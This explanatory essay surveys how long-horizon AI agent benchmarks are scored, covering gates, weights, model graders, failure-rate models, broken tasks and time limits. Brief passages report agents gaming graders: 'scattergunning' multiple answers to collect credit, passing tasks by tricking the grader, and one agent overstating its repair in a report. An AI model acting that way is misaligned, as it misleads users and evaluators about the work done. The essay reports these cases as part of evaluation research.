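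The argument against gates is that they discard information, sometimes because of a minor requirement. In another task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent must transcribe an orchestral score from a recording. It must submit the printed score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for music software to play) and a screenshot of the notation program. If any of these is missing, the agent gets zero. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% of the grade each, dynamics for 20%, and instruments and layout for 10% each.

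Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file on this task, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm the printed score or the screenshot. The run received a zero before the grader compared any notes, so the zero does not measure how well the agent transcribed the music. A missing printed score is a real failure, but a missing screenshot is much less serious, since the screenshot only helps to establish that the agent used the software. Even so, a missing screenshot alone would reduce a perfect transcription to zero.

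People could reasonably disagree about whether some faults should fail a task outright. In one sudo L7 task, the user wants trustworthy fraud labels in a training dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when it knew that problems remained. Heiner and colleagues defend this strictness by comparing the agent to a coworker whose one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of the report. That is a good reason if the user will act on the report without checking it, but a user who plans to inspect the data anyway might prefer the more thorough repair and ignore the first sentence.

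So the right rule depends on what the score is for. A gate is appropriate for judging whether someone could use the result, provided that the gate covers a flaw that would make the result unusable. For comparing two agents that both fail, the scores from before the gate are better. An evaluator who keeps the result of every check can report both. Heiner and colleagues keep these results. They don't tell the grader how serious each criterion is, but apply the severities in a separate step afterwards, so anyone with the stored verdicts can calculate the score under a different rule without grading the work again.

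### Easy credit and arbitrary weights

Partial credit is misleading if an agent can earn much of it without making progress. In the accounting example, an agent that saves the empty template in the right folder passes all three file checks and scores 0.3 under the plain average. If the file checks are gates instead, passing them alone earns no credit, so the empty template scores 0.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives little weight to the checks that an agent can see, which mostly cover file formats and simple examples. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests on harder inputs, such as rotated images, renamed fields and missing values.

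Rules about what an agent must not do also give agents easy points, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks include at least one prohibition. Agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs on these tasks but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Nearly three quarters of the failed runs had broken no prohibition. Awarding points for each prohibition respected would therefore raise the scores of most failed runs. Prohibitions work better as gates, meaning that a run earns no points for respecting them but fails if it breaks one.

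Even when every check measures real progress, the choice of weights is partly subjective and can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose two agents attempt the machining task without collisions. The first gets 60% of the surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2.0 mm. The second gets 75% within 0.3 mm but only 80% within 2.0 mm. With the published weights, the first scores 0.72 and the second about 0.77. With equal weights, the first scores 0.80 and the second about 0.78, so the order reverses.

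An engineer might be able to justify 0.70 and 0.30 by asking which errors a later finishing cut could remove. Other weights are harder to justify. Chen and colleagues score tutoring sessions by weighting the tutor's individual turns at 35%, the course of the whole dialogue at 40% and what the simulated student learned at 25%. They then multiply the result by 0.92 if the session has no clear signal that it is complete, though nothing about tutoring requires 0.92 rather than 0.85.

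The overall ranking also depends on how its designers chose to weight the scores. It averages three scores, for teaching decisions, tutoring, and work in a course-management system. GPT-5.5 averages 0.764 and Qwen3.7-Max 0.753, but if tutoring counted twice, Qwen3.7-Max would be slightly ahead. When two agents are this close, a careful evaluator would try several plausible sets of weights before calling either one better.

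### When the grader is a model

Sun and colleagues use code for 93.2% of their graders and reject any task whose only proposed test is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. They give three reasons. Judge models change between releases, which could change how agents rank unnoticed. General questions about quality are too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work. And anyone with the saved files can rerun a code grader at no cost. For the remaining tasks, such as rendered scenes and animations, they ask a model narrow yes-or-no questions and combine the answers with code.

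Some tasks, such as making a program faster, have too many good solutions for a single set of tests to fit them all. Heiner and colleagues therefore have a model read the agent's transcript, inspect and run its code, and judge each criterion. They compared three candidate models with software engineers on 293 verdicts. Each model agreed with the first engineer 85% or 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%).

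Those figures are encouraging, with some reservations. Where all three models gave the same verdict, the engineers saw that verdict before making their own decision, which may have raised the agreement. The models also differed more when picking the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon chose the same one as the first engineer in 14 of 15 pairs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in only 9. The comparison also did not include GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the benchmark.

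The effect of a grader's errors depends on the combining rule. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an agent has met. Under a plain average, flawless work scores about 0.95. Under a rule that requires all six critical criteria, flawless work passes only 0.95^6 of the time, or about 74%, if the errors are independent. If an attempt misses exactly one critical criterion and a lenient grader overlooks the miss, the attempt passes when it should fail.

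Agents can also learn to write for the grader. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, describe how this happened in a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks. The grader gave credit if the correct fact or figure appeared anywhere in the answer. In July 2026 they discovered that models were raising their scores by offering several answers to questions that had only one, which they call scattergunning. Suppose a valuation could use either a median or a mean, and the client is equally likely to want either. An agent that presents both always earns the credit, rather than half the time as it would by picking one, but the banker still has to work out which figure to use.

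Bennett and colleagues made three changes. Experts audited the tasks to make sure each had one correct answer and that the agent could find the information needed to choose it, for example in emails or earlier documents. A new judge model gives zero for any item on which the agent offers multiple answers. The agent's instructions define this behavior and warn that it earns nothing. Even with the warning, some older models had single-attempt success rates more than 20% lower than the previous kind of judge would have given them. Most newer models lost nothing, though a few had small deductions.

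The stricter judge wrongly rejects more correct items (a false negative rate of 8.0%, up from 5.3%), partly because a harmless note in parentheses can look very much like a second answer. Bennett and colleagues accept this because the judge detects far more scattergunning and is more accurate overall than the average of three human graders. They concede that giving more than one answer is arguably the right thing to do when a task really does leave something open. The penalty is therefore fair only if the audits succeeded.

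## Why full success becomes rare as tasks get longer

Longer tasks usually give an agent more to get right, and a full pass requires all or nearly all of it. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can therefore still fail most long tasks. A simple calculation roughly estimates the size of this effect, but real agents don't fully meet its assumptions, so it underestimates success on some long tasks and overestimates it on others.

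### Getting every step right

Suppose a task has n steps, one wrong step fails it, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on:

chance of a full pass = p^n

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
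|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it raises the pass rate on 500-step tasks from 0.7% to 61%. When errors are rare, the number of steps at which the agent passes half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. This number is 69 at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%, and it doubles each time the error rate halves.

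The same pass rate can occur with very different partial scores. If the agent gets 99% of steps right and the grader gives equal credit for each correct step, the mean partial score is 99% at any length, even on 500-step tasks, where the pass rate is 0.7%. If the first wrong step instead ruins everything after it, the pass rate on those tasks is still 0.7%, but the agent completes on average only about 20% of the task before going wrong.

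The arithmetic also applies to a grader with many required checks. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) presents a benchmark of 32 everyday projects with an average of 195 scoring criteria each. An agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 195 on 14% of projects, or four or five of the 32. It would need about a 99.65% chance on each criterion to have an even chance of meeting them all.

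Checks on the same piece of work are rarely independent, though, because one wrong total can make a dozen later figures wrong. Suppose the 195 criteria form 15 groups of 13, and the criteria in each group always pass or fail together. The agent still meets each criterion 99% of the time, but its chance of meeting all of them is now 0.99^15, or 86%. The chance of full success depends on the number of separate ways to fail, which can be much smaller than the number of criteria.

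### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length as the time a person needs to do it. He used data from the evaluator METR, where Kwa and colleagues had run agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports the results and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

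Ord proposed that each minute of human working time in a task carries the same risk of failure for an agent that has not yet failed. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms behave in the same way, and the result is a half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the agent's 50% time horizon. An hour of work carries the same risk of failure whether it is one 60-minute job or six 10-minute jobs.

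Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. An agent needs much shorter tasks to succeed more reliably. It could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long.

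The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew his curve over the results of six agents and judged by eye that it fit some better than METR's curve and others worse, but about as well overall, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord called this evidence suggestive and asked for a formal statistical test.

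Some evidence already conflicted with a constant failure rate, which implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that they were generally four to six times shorter. People's success rates also fell more slowly than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Alternatively, the data might include people of different ability, which also produces a slower decline.

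The statistical test came from Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter to Ord's formula:

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying failures over time. When k = 1, it is the half-life formula. The failure rate falls as t grows if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the correction and wrote that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. He estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people.

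The change matters most far from the 50% horizon. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the half-life formula. On tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, it succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 84%. Estimates at the extremes remain very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long.

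### Why the failure rate can seem to fall

A value of k below 1 can mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but it also occurs when the failure rate within each task is constant and some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half the tasks and 98% on the other half. At 100 steps, it passes 90% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones, for an average of 52%. A single rate of about 99.35% per step would also give 52%. At 500 steps, that single rate would give a pass rate of 4%, but the mixture gives 30%, because the agent still passes 61% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones.

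The agent's failure rate on each task stays constant, but the averages of 52% and 30% alone could suggest that the agent became more reliable after the first 100 steps. Most runs on the harder tasks have failed by then, so the surviving runs are mostly on easier tasks.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, provided the rates differ between tasks in the right way. It could even come from tasks whose failure rates all rise as the agent proceeds. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant failure rates and fitted a single curve, the estimate of k was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 Ord gives for most real agents. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with Ord's original idea that the failure rate is constant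 within each task.

More data of the same kind can't settle the question, because each task has only one length. Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. Zhao describes a concurrent analysis that uses METR's repeated runs and finds values of k above 1, which would mean that the risk rises as a task goes on. This interpretation depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption directly.

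### The same work inside a longer task

In Zhao's experiments, a model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the latest result by a number from one list and adds a number from the other. The results always stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic never gets harder. Each task has a 24-step version and a 48-step version that begins with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 tasks eight times at each length.

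The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48, although the sums in those 24 steps were identical. In four comparisons with new sets of tasks or different settings, the success rate fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, it fell by 32 points.

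The second half of the longer task went much worse than the first. If the failure rate were constant throughout each task, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower on average. This means at most about 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right, compared with the 76% predicted by squaring the 87% from the 24-step version.

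To find the cause, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results, and most of the loss remained. The longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points and the request for more steps lowered it by 1.3, while a change of wording in the instructions recovered 3.3, for a net fall of 9.5. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the fall. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right numbers in a longer input, and the length of the calculation mattered less. An agent that can run code would do these sums with a short program, so the size of the fall may not carry over to agents. The experiment still shows that a step's success rate can depend on the length of the task around it, which the p^n model rules out.

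Chua made a similar comparison using more realistic projects, which take place in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services and can run to thousands of steps. Later stages use the decisions, values and files that the agent produced earlier. Chua ran some of the subtasks both alone and within complete projects, with the same scoring criteria, and found that agents did substantially worse within the projects.

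The work and the criteria were the same, so the cause must lie in the surrounding project. In a project, the agent has a longer history to keep track of than on an isolated subtask, and it may also be starting from its own earlier mistakes. The comparison does not separate these two effects.

The best agent in HandsOffBench completed 31.5% of subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a fuller one, and no agent completed a whole project. At these rates, agents would complete very few projects even if length added no extra difficulty. For example, an agent with an independent 38.5% chance of completing each subtask would finish fewer than 1% of projects with five subtasks.

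Success rates can also collapse suddenly as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built families of tasks of increasing length in four settings: websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. They lengthened the operating system and database tasks by inserting extra steps, such as permission checks and filters, between the existing ones, and the website and robot tasks by joining several tasks into one.

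GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models from 2025, each attempted every set of tasks three times. As tasks got longer, success rates stayed fairly steady or declined gently at first, then dropped abruptly to near zero. The drop came very early on web tasks and later on operating system and database tasks, while success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. A p^n curve falls fastest at the beginning and flattens out as it approaches zero, so a gentle decline followed by an abrupt drop suggests that individual steps become more likely to fail at some point.

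Wang and colleagues changed the task length on purpose, so the added steps must have caused the drop in some way. But those steps brought new kinds of work. A permission check is another condition to remember, and an agent working on three joined tasks has to avoid undoing the first while doing the third. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop would remain if the extra steps were only more of the same kind of work.

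*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three shapes of decline across 10,664 runs: a p^n curve, a threshold and a straight line. The p^n curve fit best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the other eight, performance followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The type of task affected the steepness of the decline almost as much as the choice of model did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results in Lorup's group-testing campaigns had a similar cliff between five and eight stages.

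### When long chains do better than predicted

The p^n model can also be too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated web services. A typical subtask begins with a failed request, for instance because a login has expired, and the agent has to fix the problem and return a particular value. Wan and colleagues ran each subtask separately and also in chains of up to 20 within one simulated world, then compared the results on the chains with a prediction based on the single subtasks.

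Nineteen models attempted every task five times. Their average pass rate was 92.9% on single subtasks and 60.9% on chains of 20. The 60.9% includes two worlds where no model ever passed the full chain, possibly because the instructions left out steps that the grader checked. Without those worlds, the rate was 74.4%. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual subtasks, separately for each model and world, would predict only 41.4% for chains of 20. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were almost equal.

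Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The grader of a chain checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can pass without getting all 20 subtasks right. Success on different subtasks is also correlated, because a model that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the later part too. In support of the first reason, successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 requests or other tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so a chain of 20 subtasks was often much less than 20 times as much work as one.

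Even the fall from 92.9% to 74.4% comes mostly from two of the nine remaining worlds, rather than from a steady build-up of risk. The models passed only 4.2% of full chains in one of these worlds and 17.9% in the other, and the two account for 169 of the 219 failed runs. In the other seven worlds, the models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, nearly the same as their rate on single subtasks. In nearly all the failures in the two worst worlds, the agent brought the simulated services into the right state but then submitted a final answer with a wrong value or a missing field.

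Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain mainly increases the chance of meeting some part that breaks the run. Their data fit this, but they cover only nine worlds, so the size of the drop in full success depends heavily on how many of those worlds happen to contain such a part. Chains of different lengths in the same world also end with different subtasks, so some of the drop may come from which subtask was last.

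A low pass rate on a chain is consistent with either kind of decline. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) describes 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 dependent steps. Each step is a request that would take several hours of engineering, and the agent builds on the code it wrote in earlier steps. The best of nine models had a solve rate of 18.5%, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model. In the p^n model, a pass rate of 18.5% on ten-step tasks corresponds to 84% per step. The agent might be good at individual requests but fail most tasks because the chance of an error accumulates over the steps, or it might do much better than 84% on sound code and worse when building on its own. Pass rates for the same steps starting from correct code would distinguish the two.

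### Repairing errors and building on them

The p^n model treats every error as final, but an agent that runs its code and sees a failed test can fix the bug. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error. Its pass rate on 500-step tasks is then 61% rather than 0.7%. Ord took the half-life pattern as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues had already seen some progress in transcripts of failed runs, where a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

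Errors that the agent doesn't notice can cause others. Wang and colleagues give the example of a database agent that builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses the table, so all of the results are too high. If the task requires every result to be right, the later errors don't affect the pass rate, because the first uncorrected error is enough to fail the run. They do lower the partial score, and they make a late repair harder, since the agent must correct the table and everything that depends on it.

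Professional projects have many dependencies of this kind. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 11 real projects in fields such as law, finance and drug safety, with 150 subtasks in total. An agent keeps its files from one subtask to the next while new documents and client feedback arrive. In one project, the agent's due diligence findings inform the terms of a loan, which then go into a financial model. If a client corrects a payment amount, the agent has to change the schedule that the calculations use, not just note the correction in a list of changes.

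Liu and colleagues scored each subtask when the agent submitted it, then scored the complete set of files at the end. All seven agents scored lower on this final delivery than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. The best agent scored at least 90 on half of the subtasks but 65.0 on the final delivery. In one final delivery, the closing memo and the task register were inconsistent about what was holding up the project. However, the drop in scores doesn't only reflect spreading errors, because the final grader also checks whether the files agree and whether the client could use the whole package. An agent could lose points on these checks without having made a new mistake in any subtask.

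It is easier to see how well agents repair their errors in puzzles, because a program can determine exactly when a position is lost. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games, which they played by clicking and dragging on the screen. In Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving their screws into a few empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole. Once no holes are left, the player can no longer finish the level, but the game gives no warning and only rejects further moves.

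The human player whom Zhang and colleagues used for comparison reached such a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels (75%), while agents did so in 173 of 439 (39%). The human still completed every level by restarting and trying something different, and clearly not by avoiding fatal mistakes. No agent completed the hard set. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because there was only one human, who got further and met harder levels.

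Zhang and colleagues then placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 of these lost positions to test whether it would detect the problem. Without help, it got out of 8 of them. In about two thirds of the runs, it attributed the problem to a missed click and tried other targets. When they gave it a hint that the board required recovery, it got out of 23. The hint didn't improve its play afterwards. Across this experiment and its repeats with two related models, none of 153 continuations completed the level, and 34 of the 45 runs that recovered after a hint then created a new dead end.

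Having a record of the failure didn't help either. In a separate set of retries, some agents kept a full record of the lost attempt, some kept their own summary of it, and some started with no record. None completed the level, and 79% of GPT-5.6 Sol's retries ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed the controls or a lack of information, and none mentioned that the free holes had run out. To repair this sort of error, an agent has to notice it, find the real cause and change its plan. These agents usually needed help with the first step and then failed at the other two.

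The results on games also fit the simple multiplication. Most assignments in LongPuzzleBench consist of three to ten consecutive levels with a total time limit of one hour, and an agent must solve each level to reach the next. On the assignments with ten levels, Kimi K3 solved 92.6% of the levels it reached. The p^n model predicts that it would complete 46% of these assignments, and it completed four of the eight. Multiplication also turns small differences on single levels into larger differences on whole assignments. Across the benchmark, GPT-6 Sol solved 95.4% of the levels it reached and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91.7%, but they completed 82.8% and 71.1% of the assignments, respectively.

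Within a single level, length explains much less. Of the 84 assignments that the ten general-purpose agents completed using only clicks and drags, 52 were from the easiest tier of each game, but harder tiers usually need more careful planning as well as more moves. The longest level, in the game Nut and Bolt, took the human 1,106 clicks and drags. GPT-6 Astra solved it, and from the same position it needed 65 changes to the board where the human needed 431. The only assignment it failed was the hard set of Bolt Unscrew, where a move that looks like progress can fill the last free hole. In Nut and Bolt, by contrast, finished stacks stay on the screen as a record of progress.

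## Causes of a zero other than task length

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail, but a pass rate of zero can have other causes. The tier may have too few tasks for a rare success to show up. Some of its tasks may be impossible to pass as written. The agent may have run out of time, or it may lack a tool, the ability to see images or specialist knowledge. An evaluator can test for each of these, and some of the tests take almost no effort.

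### Too few tasks to show a rare success

Codex with GPT-5.5 passed none of the 38 tasks in the Last-Exam tier. If an agent's true pass rate is p, and its result on one task has no bearing on the others, then

chance of passing none of n tasks = (1 − p)^n

An agent can score zero by chance. If its true pass rate is 5% and task outcomes are independent, it has a 14% chance (0.95^38) of passing none of 38 tasks.

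The same formula gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero. Statisticians often draw the line at the rate where a zero would occur only 5% of the time. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tasks attempted, none passed | Upper bound on the true pass rate | Chance of a zero if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% |
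| 20 | 13.9% | 36% |
| 38 | 7.6% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | practically 0 |

A pass rate of zero on 38 tasks is compatible with any true rate up to about 7.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same limit and is easier to do mentally.

The bound still holds when tasks vary in difficulty. A zero is then less likely than the formula predicts for the same average pass rate, so the bound is higher than it needs to be. For example, an agent that always passes one of 38 tasks and never passes the others has an average pass rate of 2.6% but never scores zero.

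The independence of the tasks matters more. Several tasks may need the same program, and if its license server is down, they all fail together. If the 38 tasks were 19 pairs that always pass or fail together, n would be 19 and the upper bound on the pass rate would rise to 14.6%.

Pooling agents does not justify a tighter bound, because their failures are not independent. Twelve of the 16 mainstream agents passed nothing on Last-Exam, which makes 456 failures, and n = 456 would give a bound of 0.65%. But all 456 failures come from the same 38 tasks. If the grader for one task rejects correct work, all twelve agents fail it, and eleven of those failures add no information. The pool also leaves out the four agents that did pass a task, which would make the bound too low even if the failures were independent.

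Repeating a single agent's runs is more useful, though it answers a narrower question. If the agent made three independent runs at each of the 38 tasks and never passed, the upper bound on its average pass rate on those tasks would fall to 2.6%. An evaluator needs more tasks to learn about hard tasks in general.

### Tasks that no agent could pass

If a task is broken so that it can't be passed, every agent fails it, so broken tasks are concentrated among the tasks that appear hardest. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are broken in this way, and 95 of the other 950 are too hard for any current agent. Then 145 tasks have no passes, and about a third of those are broken, compared with 5% of the whole benchmark.

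Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found about that share in practice. They converted more than 80 benchmarks to run in Harbor, a common program for agent evaluations, and searched 54 of them for tasks that were hard for good reasons.

| Stage | How tasks got through | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | All tasks from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Difficulty filter | Three leading models, each in two harnesses, succeeded in at most a third of 18 runs | 1,311 |
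| Automated audit | A model compared the instructions with the tests and with what agents had done | 307 |
| Human review | 14 reviewers checked the tasks, then a panel of three made the selection | 100 |
| Repair | Reviewers fixed faulty tasks and dropped those they couldn't fix or that became too easy | 82 |

The automated audit and the human reviewers both required that the tests match the instructions and that the difficulty come from the work itself, such as reasoning or specialist skill, and not from unstated formatting rules. The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of their candidates as broken. The share of broken tasks was probably higher before the automated audit, which had already removed more than three quarters of the tasks it checked.

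In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, the grader waited for simulated events that never happened, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. The conversion to Harbor caused this defect, and the original GAIA2 may be fine. In a programming task from SWE-bench Pro, the tests required particular identifiers and log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution failed.

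The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed only 28.0% of the 82 surviving tasks, which are called Harbor-Index. Shi and colleagues ran nine models in two harnesses each. Of the 1,259 failures, 453 (36%) were timeouts with no answer, 361 (29%) were near misses and 445 (35%) were answers that were far off.

*Harbor-Index*, Terminal-Bench's announcement of the collection, also describes a check on the finished tasks in which a model reread 1,414 runs, with access to each task's files, and judged whether the grader had been right. It found 39 wrongly failed runs, about 3% of all failures. Wrong failures can be much more common on benchmarks without such repairs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failures it audited on five benchmarks were wrong. The grader had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of the audited failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%.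 Because the sample was small, the true total could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%. The audit found no wrong failures among the 24 from WorkArena, but wrong rejections made up 21.7% of the audited failures from WebArena.

Reading a task's files doesn't reveal every defect. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision in which maintainers repaired or removed 480 of 731 programming tasks, a model first compared the instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything. After human review, 161 tasks remained flagged. Four agents then attempted every task, and a model classified each failure as the agent's fault or the task's. This second check flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed.

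The most direct test is to run a solution that should pass. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, did this with 125 command-line tasks from the production archive of Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had passed honestly. They put each task into the first of these categories that fit:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task author's own solution failed | 14 |
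| Faults in the computing environment caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| The author's solution passed every time someone ran it | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Only 78 of the 125 zeros, or 62%, came from tasks with a solution known to work and no visible defect. In one of the others, all 18 attempts ended in an environment failure before the agent did any real work. Even some of the 78 are uncertain, because the archive has only one run of the author's solution for 53 of them. A passing solution also shows only that the grader accepts one approach, and the grader might still reject other correct ones.

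A task's pass rate is a poor guide to whether it is faulty. Among submissions that reviewers rejected, agents passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and broken or unpredictable ones 18%. A sound but difficult task could easily have the same rate.

The 16 mainstream agents recorded four passes on Last-Exam, so at least 34 of its 38 tasks had no pass from any of them to show that the task is possible on the benchmark's own machines. A pass isn't conclusive proof either. *Veritas* (2026), an audit, found that the graders for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted deliberately corrupted output. When a tier has only one recorded pass, someone should inspect the work behind that pass.

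### Time limits

Running out of time explains little of the near-zero pass rate on Last-Exam, although an agent that is still working at the time limit usually fails. Sun and colleagues report how often runs reached the five-hour limit and how those runs scored.

| Measure | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that hit the limit | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Mean partial score of those runs | 39.2% | 17.7% | 1.3% |
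| Mean partial score of all other runs | 48.6% | 25.9% | 7.0% |

Runs on Last-Exam hit the limit about twice as often as runs on the other tiers. But even if all the Last-Exam runs that hit the limit had passed, the tier's average pass rate would have risen by only 6.4 percentage points. The scores of those runs suggest that most were far from passing, although a gate can result in a zero when the agent has done a lot of work but hasn't yet written the required file.

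Agents that took longer on this tier didn't do better either. Codex with GPT-5.5 spent 111 hours on the 38 tasks and passed none, while ALE-Claw with the same model spent 18 hours and passed one.

On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* the limit matters much more. Runs averaged 88.9 minutes under a limit of 90. That average is somewhat misleading, since one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes, well beyond the stated limit. The other 16 models averaged about 83 minutes, which is still close to it. Of 660 runs that fell short of the 0.95 pass threshold, 518 (79%) ended because time ran out. In another 19% the agent stopped by itself, and 3% were harness errors. (The breakdown is incomplete, because 732 of the benchmark's 782 runs fell short of the threshold.)

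The timed-out runs had mean partial scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so a timeout doesn't mean that a little more time would have been enough. The designers also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the same 90-minute limit, so the limit helped determine which tasks ended up in the benchmark.

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) directly measures how much extra time improves an agent's score. The agent works for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. The harness records the agent's best score so far on each task, and the table gives the average over all tasks on a scale from 0 to 100.

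| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 1.5 between the eighth and twelfth. These averages closely follow the curve

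S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β determines how steeply the score climbs in between. The same kind of curve also fits 28-hour runs of four models on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs of two models on 18 tasks. By this measure, extra time always helps a little, but each further hour adds less once a run is well under way.

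Only the average score follows a smooth curve. On a single task, the score may stay flat for hours and then jump, so the curve can't be used to predict whether a particular timed-out run was about to succeed. Extra time is also unusually useful on EdgeBench because agents can submit work during a run, get feedback from the hidden grader and try again, which agents on Agents' Last Exam can't do. The scores are averages of partial credit, so they don't show how many more tasks an agent would complete with more time.

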